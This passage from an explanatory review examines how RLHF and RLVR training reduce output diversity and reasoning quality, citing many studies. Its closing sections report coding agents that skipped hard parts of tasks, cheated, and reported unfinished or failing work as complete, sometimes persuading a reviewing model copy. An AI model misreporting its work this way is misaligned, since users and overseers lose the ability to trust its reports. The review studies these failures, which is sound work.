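Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but argue that these figures lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to different prompts, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a length, so they would score much higher even if they expressed different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect by pairing original answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

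The original study found that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times as many, so some convergence remains after the correction. The count of eight models is also less striking because, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, 50 answers drawn at random would come from only about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

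The study's most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were scattered over many comparisons. The answers were more concentrated on one idea than the original description implied. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on newer models, which makes it an unusually strong example of uniform answers.

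Neither study shows whether people would do better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and a model that overuses it may be reproducing its training text faithfully.

### How a taste for the familiar narrows the output

Surveys report that RLHF and similar training reduce variety. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes RLHF models as generalising impressively to new prompts while producing low-entropy output, in which a few answers take most of the probability. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of semantic diversity, or variety in what the answers mean, citing work that Kirk and colleagues first released in 2023. The models in that work are now several generations old.

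Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Suppose that raters reward an answer *y* for its real merit, *r*₀(*y*), but also a little for being the sort of text one expects. The probability of the answer under the starting model, π₀(*y*), can stand for how expected it is. The reward is then

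*r*(*y*) = *r*₀(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*)

where α is the weight of familiarity. With this reward, the earlier formula for ideal training with a KL weight of λ makes the probability of each answer proportional to

π₀(*y*)^γ × e^(*r*₀(*y*)/λ), where γ = 1 + α/λ

If several answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. The tuned model then produces each answer with probability proportional to its starting probability raised to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever raters favour familiar answers.

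A starting model might give two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. If training cubes these probabilities, the weights become 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, so the answers then appear about 77% and 23% of the time. If the next model starts from there and is trained the same way, the more common answer reaches 97%. Each answer is still as good as it was, so a judge who reads them one at a time will see no decline.

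Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The fitted α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model (one that has only been pretrained) supplied the probabilities.

The direction of this result is convincing, but its numbers can't go straight into the formula, because the fit used log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, a coefficient of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 for a 100-token answer, and with λ at 0.1 the power would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Even that small increase above 1 would triple the odds between two answers whose log-probabilities differ by 20, a plausible gap for long texts. The pairs were also matched only on correctness,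 so raters may have preferred the more predictable answers because they were clearer, which wouldn't be a bias.

Besides raters, reward models are probably also a cause. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores agreed less with those ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model can therefore favour one of several equally good answers even though people don't share that preference, and training will make that answer more common.

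### Whether the variety is still there

If training has only suppressed the less familiar answers, a prompt should be able to bring them back. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, replaces the usual request for one story or joke with a request for five, each with its probability. A model that gives the most typical reply to every prompt should reply to this one with a typical spread of answers, which may resemble the spread it learned in pretraining.

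In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet name American states and give a probability for each, then compared the average probabilities with how often each state appears in a large body of web text. The two distributions were close, with a KL divergence of 0.12, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

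The prompt contains no jokes or stories, so the extra material came from the model. This is good evidence that the model could still produce varied answers, but weaker evidence that the original spread survived intact. About a third of the base model's diversity didn't return, and the experiment can't show whether a better prompt would have recovered it. A model that writes five answers in a row also has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them, which even a model with a narrow range could do to some extent.

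Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling apparently comes from asking for a list of answers, and asking for their probabilities as well may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers, measuring how much of the range of possible answers each covered. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. When the instructions were in the system prompt, adding probabilities helped both models slightly.

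Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, more clearly separate describing a distribution from sampling from it. When they sent GPT-4o 200 requests to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in every reply. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%. Six rewordings of the sampling request and an explicit step-by-step procedure barely helped.

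A user can get ten different ideas by asking for a list of ten. If ten thousand users each ask for one idea, and the prompt relies on the model to vary its choice, most of them will probably get the same one. Software could avoid this by requesting a list each time and picking an item at random.

The failure of one method is weak evidence that others will fail. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which changes how the software picks each token and is supposed to increase variety, but the answers remained very similar. In the edition that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Jiang and colleagues concluded that the solution had to come from training. In another edition, they put this less strongly, calling training one crucial component alongside changes made when the model is in use. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people who rated min-p's output in its developers' own studies had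 not found it more varied, so its failure was to be expected.

The researchers then tried five new wordings of the metaphor request on 15 models. With the most effective wordings, such as one telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be labelled fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and a larger share of the answers could not be labelled. The researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

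### Which training narrows the output

Jang and colleagues also measured the narrowing at each stage of training for OLMo-2, whose developers released the model from every stage. They asked the model for samples from five known distributions and calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed shares. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

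| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.236 |
| After fine-tuning on worked examples | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences | 0.411 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 |

Training on worked examples did nearly as much damage as training on preferences, although it involves no ratings of pairs. The tuned version of Mistral 7B, whose published recipe includes no RLHF, was also much worse than its base model. Raters' taste for familiar text can't explain either result. Further pretraining on code didn't harm a Qwen model, so extra training in itself doesn't seem to be responsible. The distance shrank when the researchers applied only a fraction of the parameter change from instruction tuning, and grew when they exaggerated that change.

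These tests used choices between a few options, so variety in essays may behave differently. The base models were also poor at the harder distributions, so tuning worsened an existing weakness. Not every kind of fine-tuning narrows the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of the text, whether it starts with too much or too little.

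### The complaint that newer models write worse

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he was responding to complaints that its prose was unwieldy, and said OpenAI had put coding and reasoning first. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) adds that users compared it unfavourably with the older GPT-4.5, and that Altman hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

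The admission deserves some weight because it goes against the company's interest, but it isn't a measurement, and it compares two different models. To show that GPT-5.2's writing was degraded in the sense used here, someone would have to get better prose from GPT-5.2 itself, for example by describing the style they wanted or supplying a sample of it.

Jared Friedman of Y Combinator makes a stronger claim in a call for startups, which Fogarty reproduces. He writes that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at code and mathematics, and that the rewards that make them good at code "actively flatten voice and style". He gives no data, and he is looking for companies to invest in. Altman's account, that writing got less attention, would also explain the complaints.

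If Friedman is right, a training run that rewards only code should produce worse prose at later checkpoints than at earlier ones. If writing was merely neglected, its quality should stay roughly level. The OLMo-2 figures are weak evidence against Friedman's account, since RLVR added only 0.03 to the distance while each of the two earlier stages added about 0.09. But the figures come from one modest model and measure variety, not style.

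Other judgements conflict. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, written the week after GPT-5 came out in 2025, called it clearly better at creative writing than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 was a later model, so both verdicts may be right. In *AI #176 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi finds AI prose, especially Claude's, increasingly hard to read, but wonders whether he is unusual in minding this.

None of these accounts includes a blind comparison or a writing benchmark score, so they aren't enough to tell whether the writing got worse or readers' tastes changed. Readers who see the same phrase every day will tire of it even if the models use it no more often than before, much as Chatbot Arena's voters came to judge unchanged models more harshly. The count of "I'd" does show that the models changed, but whether that change is for the worse is a matter of taste.

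A blind test should therefore compare frozen versions of the older and newer models in two ways. Judges should see a single answer from each model, with the prompt and length held constant, and separately a set of ten answers from each model to ten different prompts. If they prefer the older model only when they see ten answers at once, repetition is the likely problem. If they also prefer its single answers, the newer model's individual texts have got worse by the judges' standards. Asking editors to mark specific faults would help to show what those standards are, since editors do this more consistently than they label texts as slop.

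### When sameness is no fault

Users often want less variety. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol, or for a thousand product descriptions in a house style, doesn't need varied answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity produces random and unhelpful answers. Even someone who asks for one metaphor may be well served by a common one, such as a river. Less variety harms people who need a range of ideas and readers who meet the same idea everywhere. A narrow range therefore counts as degraded output only if the user wanted variety and the same model could have supplied it at an acceptable quality.

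Some stock phrasing also comes from the training text. A model trained on millions of business reports will write like a business report without any reward for doing so. To find out whether later training is to blame, a tester can count how often a phrase appears in human writing of the same kind, in the base model's output and in the tuned model's output. If the base model uses it as often as people do and the tuned model uses it no more often, the phrase is a human cliché. If only the tuned model overuses it, later training is the likely source, as with the goblins in OpenAI's models. Both causes can also contribute, because under the sharpening formula a phrase that people already favoured slightly can end up in nearly every answer.

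## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

When a model solves a mathematics problem, RLVR usually scores only the final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which a program gives 1 if the answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, sometimes with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer separate. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model's argument is valid, whether a reader could follow it, or whether the model admitted that it was unsure.

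Many experiments on this subject use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. Each answer then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens about two times in three on a problem the model solves 5% of the time.

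### One attempt or many

Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models with their base models, the versions from which the reinforcement learning started. They measured pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern was similar for code and for problems with pictures. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR version at *k* = 128.

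An invented case with two problems shows how a model can improve on average while solving fewer problems.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Before RLVR, the model is almost certain to solve problem A within 64 attempts, and its probability of solving problem B is 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%. After RLVR, it never solves problem B, however many attempts it makes. The old version is already slightly ahead at three attempts. The new version is still better for someone who reads only the first answer, but the old one is better for someone who has an automatic checker and can run 64 attempts.

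Yue and colleagues tracked both scores in one of their own training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
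| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. A developer who watched only the score on the training problems would have seen steady progress throughout.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of RLVR models comes from their base models and is bounded by them. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RLVR model solved 19, all among those 23. On a sample of coding problems, the RLVR model solved only one that its starting model had not. These results are consistent with RLVR mainly making a model more reliable at problems it could already solve.

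Their analysis of perplexity is less convincing. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens, and the RLVR model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. But the test used only two problems, and a rare step may barely affect the average. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises perplexity by only about 1%, even though the base model would hardly ever generate that token.

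By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every *k*. Further training therefore doesn't have to cause a loss at high *k*, though here the new skill came from the stronger model.

### Grading the reasoning as well

Pass@*k* gives full credit for a correct answer even if the reasoning is bad. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-pass@*k*, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. If 5 of 100 attempts have the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, pass@10 is 42% and CoT-pass@10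 is 10%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each one several times. Under ordinary pass@*k*, the base model caught up as usual. Under CoT-pass@*k*, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every *k* up to 1,024. The effect was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and on Minerva the RLVR model showed no improvement. They thought this was probably because its training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva contains many physics problems and allows answers in freer forms.

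The weak point of this reply is the judge, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. It may be biased towards arguments written in the style of such models. But Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand, and the RLVR model scored well even when they required every verdict on a solution to be favourable.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read solutions themselves. They removed the AIME problems whose answers the base model could sometimes guess without working them out, then looked at those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Of the six problems they could judge, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for five and the RLVR model for four. On the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level exercises, the base model did so for 24 of 25 and the RLVR model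 for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain all of the base models' success at high *k*, although the AIME counts are tiny. It is even less likely to explain the results on code, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers should improve arguments. Suppose that a share *s* of the model's arguments are sound, that a sound argument leads to the right answer with probability *a*, and that a flawed one does so with a lower probability *b*. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

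- sound arguments: (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*)/σ
- flawed arguments: −*s*(*a* − *b*)/σ

Sound arguments have a positive average advantage whenever *a* exceeds *b*. With invented values of *s* = 0.3, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, the average advantage is about +1.00 for sound arguments and −0.43 for unsound ones.

But training acts on individual answers, and a flawed argument that reaches the right answer gets the same advantage as a sound one, +1.20 in this example. About a third of the answers that training encourages here have flawed arguments. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model's answers to most of the easier training questions were correct close to 100% of the time after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

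### When the explanation does no work

An argument can also be useless without containing a mistake. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer and whether anyone else could use it. To test the effect on the answer, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. If it hardly changed, the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began. To test whether others could use the reasoning, they removed the answer from it and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, with and without the original question. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. This test is lenient, since reasoning can pass it with steps missing.

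Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Accuracy improved, but the reasoning had less effect on the answer in 19 tasks and became less sufficient to establish the answer in 17. By the end of training, cutting the reasoning short made very little difference to the answer in 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points, presumably because the model needed the reasoning to solve those tasks. On a matrix-rearranging task, the model could get more answers right while its explanations shrank to vague or incomplete plans.

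Where the reasoning did so little, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Poor reasoning in such cases is a loss to a student or an auditor, though not to a user who wants only the answer. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with an added reward for reasoning that mattered and that a checker could use. This matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR and produced better explanations, so correct answers did not require poor explanations. A short round of fine-tuning on good examples before RLVR also helped. Both remedies involved retraining, so they don't show whether the original RLVR models could have explained their answers properly if asked.

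### Olympiad proofs

Olympiad problems often ask for a proof, which an answer checker can't mark. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts mark the proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*). Models that did very well on contests with numerical answers scored under 5%. Some faults looked like habits from answer-only training. Models boxed a final answer when the problem didn't need one, and inferred general rules from a few small cases. Checking small cases often finds the right number, which is all an answer checker can reward.

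In July 2025, four months after the low March scores, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The March scores therefore did not show a lasting limit of language models.

The recovery is weaker evidence that answer-only training had caused the poor proofs. If the March models could write good proofs but tended to stop at the answer, a different reward should have produced good proofs quickly. But the July models were newer and may have been better at mathematics. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to get better proofs from one of the March models, for example by sampling many and having experts mark the best, or by fine-tuning it on a few proofs of unrelated theorems. The boxed answers are good evidence that training shaped how the models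 presented their work, but not that the models could have produced a valid proof.

### Longer training, and training on failures

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that RLVR had not run long enough. The usual example is ProRL, a project that continued the reinforcement learning for much longer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, the range of problems ProRL's model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL's developers detected new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss on pass@*k*.

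Continuing the same training can also make the loss worse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their explanation is that a problem soon stops affecting pass@256. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success, so raising the success rate further can't improve the score. But training continues on such problems, which makes the solutions the model already produces most often even more common, and rare solutions to other problems disappear. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that problems the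 model never solves provide no successful reasoning for training to reinforce.

Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Chen and colleagues infer that RLVR creates new ability and that the overall decline hides it. The newly solved problems alone are weak evidence of new ability, because Xu and colleagues found that an unchanged model can solve some of its "unsolvable" problems on a second run.

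Chen and colleagues also trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard benchmarks, even though such training never rewards a correct solution. It penalises every wrong answer, even when the whole group fails, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely. Some of the probability they lose apparently goes to correct solutions that the mistakes had crowded out. The result is better evidence that choosing different training problems can avoid the loss than that the model learned new ways to reason.

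They built a training method on this finding, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%. A standard method reduced pass@256 to 68.7%. The new method was less accurate on single attempts than GRPO, which reached 39.6%. Its ten-point gain in pass@256 on AIME 2025 amounts to only three problems, because the contest has 30.

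Chen and colleagues attribute part of the early gain in pass@1 from RLVR to models learning to present their answers in the format the checker requires, rather than to better mathematics. When they accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark.

### When the output limit decides the result

The token limit also affects these comparisons, because base models often run longer than their RLVR versions and are cut off more often. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested DeepScaleR, an RLVR model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. The last two columns give DeepScaleR's lead over the base model in percentage points.

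| Token limit | Base model's responses cut off | DeepScaleR's responses cut off | Lead at one attempt | Lead at the most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (64 attempts) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (256 attempts) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (64 attempts) |

The curves did not cross at the lowest limit. They crossed at the middle limit, but by too little to rule out chance, and only the highest limit gave a statistically supported crossover. More than half of DeepScaleR's original lead at one attempt also disappeared once the limit was high enough for the base model to finish its answers.

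Yang retested nine published RLVR models at the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one showed both a reliable early lead and a reliable later loss, and only narrowly, before any correction for testing so many models. The four models that Yue and colleagues had also used all fell behind their base models somewhere between 25 and 74 attempts, but three of these losses could have been chance. They may still be real, since Yang calculated that the test in one of the comparisons had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size it seemed to show. Testing more problems improves the chance of detecting a loss much more than making more attempts at each one.

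A dispute in 2025 shows how an output limit can be mistaken for a reasoning limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the list alone would take more than 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write. Critics also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In informal tests, models could write a short program that printed the moves for a tower they had failed to solve by listing them.

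These replies explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not on the smaller ones, where the model had room to write out a full solution. On those, a model may know the method and still fail. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete all 1,023 moves for ten discs only about 36% of the time. This limits long, exact work without tools, but it is a much narrower limit than an inability to reason.

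### Problems locked onto a wrong answer

Yang tested whether crossovers remain when few responses are cut off, using 1,060 competition problems absent from DeepScaleR's training data and allowing up to 32,000 tokens per response. DeepScaleR led its base model by 7.6 points with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 2.0 with 128. ProRL's model led by 11.4 points with one attempt and trailed by 2.1 with 128, so its longer training had not prevented a crossover on these problems. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. Larger models may be less affected, but these two were also trained differently from DeepScaleR and ProRL's model.

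Yang then trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. The same model fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

Training made most hard problems easier, but 2% to 3% of those that the base model could solve fell to zero successes, and these accounted for the whole loss at high *k*. ProRL's base model, for example, solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. On the problems that fell to zero, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the one the base model had given most frequently.

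Yang explains this by how a problem's wrong answers are distributed. In two invented problems, the base model is right 10% of the time. The remaining 90% is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers in the first problem, but all goes to one tempting mistake in the second. Suppose training squares every probability, as in the sharpening of creative writing, and also multiplies the weight of the right answer by 5.

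| Wrong answers | Weight of right answer | Total weight of wrong answers | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 90 | 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 | 90 × 0.01² = 0.009 | 85% |
| All the same | 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 6% |

Without the squaring, success would rise to 36% on both problems, so rewarding correct answers need not harm performance on any problem. The harm comes when training also exaggerates whatever was already common.

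Yang also tested whether help could restore the trained model's success on these locked problems. Yang gave it the opening of a correct solution by the base model, up to 4,096 tokens long, which is more help than a fair elicitation test would allow. The trained model still failed to recover on most of the problems. This suggests that training had turned an unreliable skill into something close to a capability limit on these problems, although Yang did not try light fine-tuning, which might have restored the skill. A user would need the base model or another model rather than a better prompt.

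### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repeated attempts at one task also show whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 80, 90, 110 and 120 equally often has no bias and a variance of 250. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the incoherence of the errors, which measures the share of error that comes from variance rather than the amount of error. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

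One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, increased as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than its median on a problem, so the pattern is not only due to hard problems needing more reasoning. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence. Larger models were less incoherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks size made no difference or increased incoherence.

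If optimisation has degraded a model, its errors should show mainly bias. A model rewarded for a shortcut in training should take it repeatedly, and Hägele and colleagues also classify reward hacking as bias. The locked problems are an extreme case. A capability limit can produce either bias or variance, since a model with a misconception repeats it, while a model that has no idea may guess differently each time. A fault in the service, such as the bug that made Claude pick improbable tokens in August 2025, should add variance. A stricter or mistaken judge changes which answers count as correct, and this appears as bias even when the model hasn't changed.

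When errors on long tasks come mostly from variance, a trained habit is therefore somewhat less likely to be the main cause, but it is still possible. A reward that encourages a model to stop checking its work could lead to careless mistakes in a different place each time. Variance's share of the error can also fall because RLVR has made outputs more uniform, even if the work hasn't improved.

The split is more useful for choosing a remedy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong ones, the most common of several answers will usually be correct. If the other 60% all go to one wrong answer, choosing the most common answer will usually make accuracy worse. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining several attempts reduces incoherence, but noted that this may be impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone. Their method also needs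 a well-defined correct result, so it is of little use for assessing an essay or a market analysis.

### Guessing, overthinking and stopping early

An answer-only reward gives a model no reason to admit ignorance. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", which scores zero. Penalising wrong answers doesn't change this if an admission gets the same penalty, as it would have under the reward Chen and colleagues used, which was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The reward has to score an admission higher than a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores 1, an admission 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the probability of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is one half for *c* = 1.

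Wang and colleagues state that rewarding only the final answer encourages guessing and invented reasoning. The incentive is clear, but it doesn't show how much guessing RLVR has added. On the locked problems, over 99% of the trained model's attempts ended naturally with a boxed answer, although it never solved them. However, a reply without a boxed answer would have counted as wrong, so declining to answer would not have scored any better. A fairer test would include full instructions for declining, and compare how often versions from before and after RLVR decline problems they can't solve.

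The same reward can encourage reasoning that is longer than a problem needs. Wen and colleagues suggest that long arguments are right more often on average, so training favours length even on easy problems, where it adds nothing. But RLVR doesn't always lengthen responses. In Yang's tests, RLVR greatly reduced the share of DeepScaleR's responses that hit the token limit, while the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-OR1 hit the limit in 7.6% of responses, compared with 2.8% for its base model.

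There is less evidence that models abandon reasoning too early. Backtracking became rarer in the puzzle-trained model described earlier, and on the locked problems a model settled on a wrong answer before reaching its length limit. Neither result shows that continuing would have led to the right answer. On the locked problems it probably wouldn't have, since the model usually failed even when it started from thousands of tokens of correct work.

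## Cut corners in long agent tasks

After working for hours, a coding agent leaves its user to judge both the work and a report on it. The work may fill hundreds of files, so many users read only the report. Either can be worse than the model could have made it, and the two may fail for different reasons. For example, an agent may be unable to finish a program but still able to report that it is unfinished.

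### Greenblatt's account

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes such failures at length. Ryan Greenblatt, who was also first author on the password-locked models study, based it mainly on his own use of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Much of this use was on hard-to-check tasks, whose results neither a program nor a quick look by an expert can grade reliably, and many runs were long and unsupervised. He expected people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see far fewer problems.

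On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 quite consistently left parts out and then reported the whole task as finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where mistakes were likely and nobody could tell at a glance whether the work was complete. Its reports described what it had done at length and understated or omitted the gaps.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one task while it runs another. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran unchanged code. In its report, the model described the old functions as a way to keep the program compatible with older code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

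Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the reviewer was sometimes persuaded by the worker's write-up that the job was done. Runs that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress. Reviewers caught more cheating when Greenblatt told them which kind to look for.

Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt thinks this was mostly because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was five times larger. He also saw it cheat much more, in well over half of the runs on some kinds of task. But he had started giving his agents harder work around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so the comparison is weak evidence of a difference between the two models.

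### Whether the models could have done better

Greenblatt's main evidence that the models were not at their limit is that when he asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said at once that they had not. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script reported errors, but the agent told him the job was done. He then found that the machines did not work, and the agent turned out to have known about the errors.

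An agent may admit that a task is incomplete only because the user's question implied it. Greenblatt noticed this when he asked an agent to look for issues in sound work, and it repeatedly asked him which issue he was hinting at. But a user can check an admission that a program doesn't use its new functions by looking at the files. If the admission is correct and the agent's logs contained the information, the agent could have written a more accurate report.

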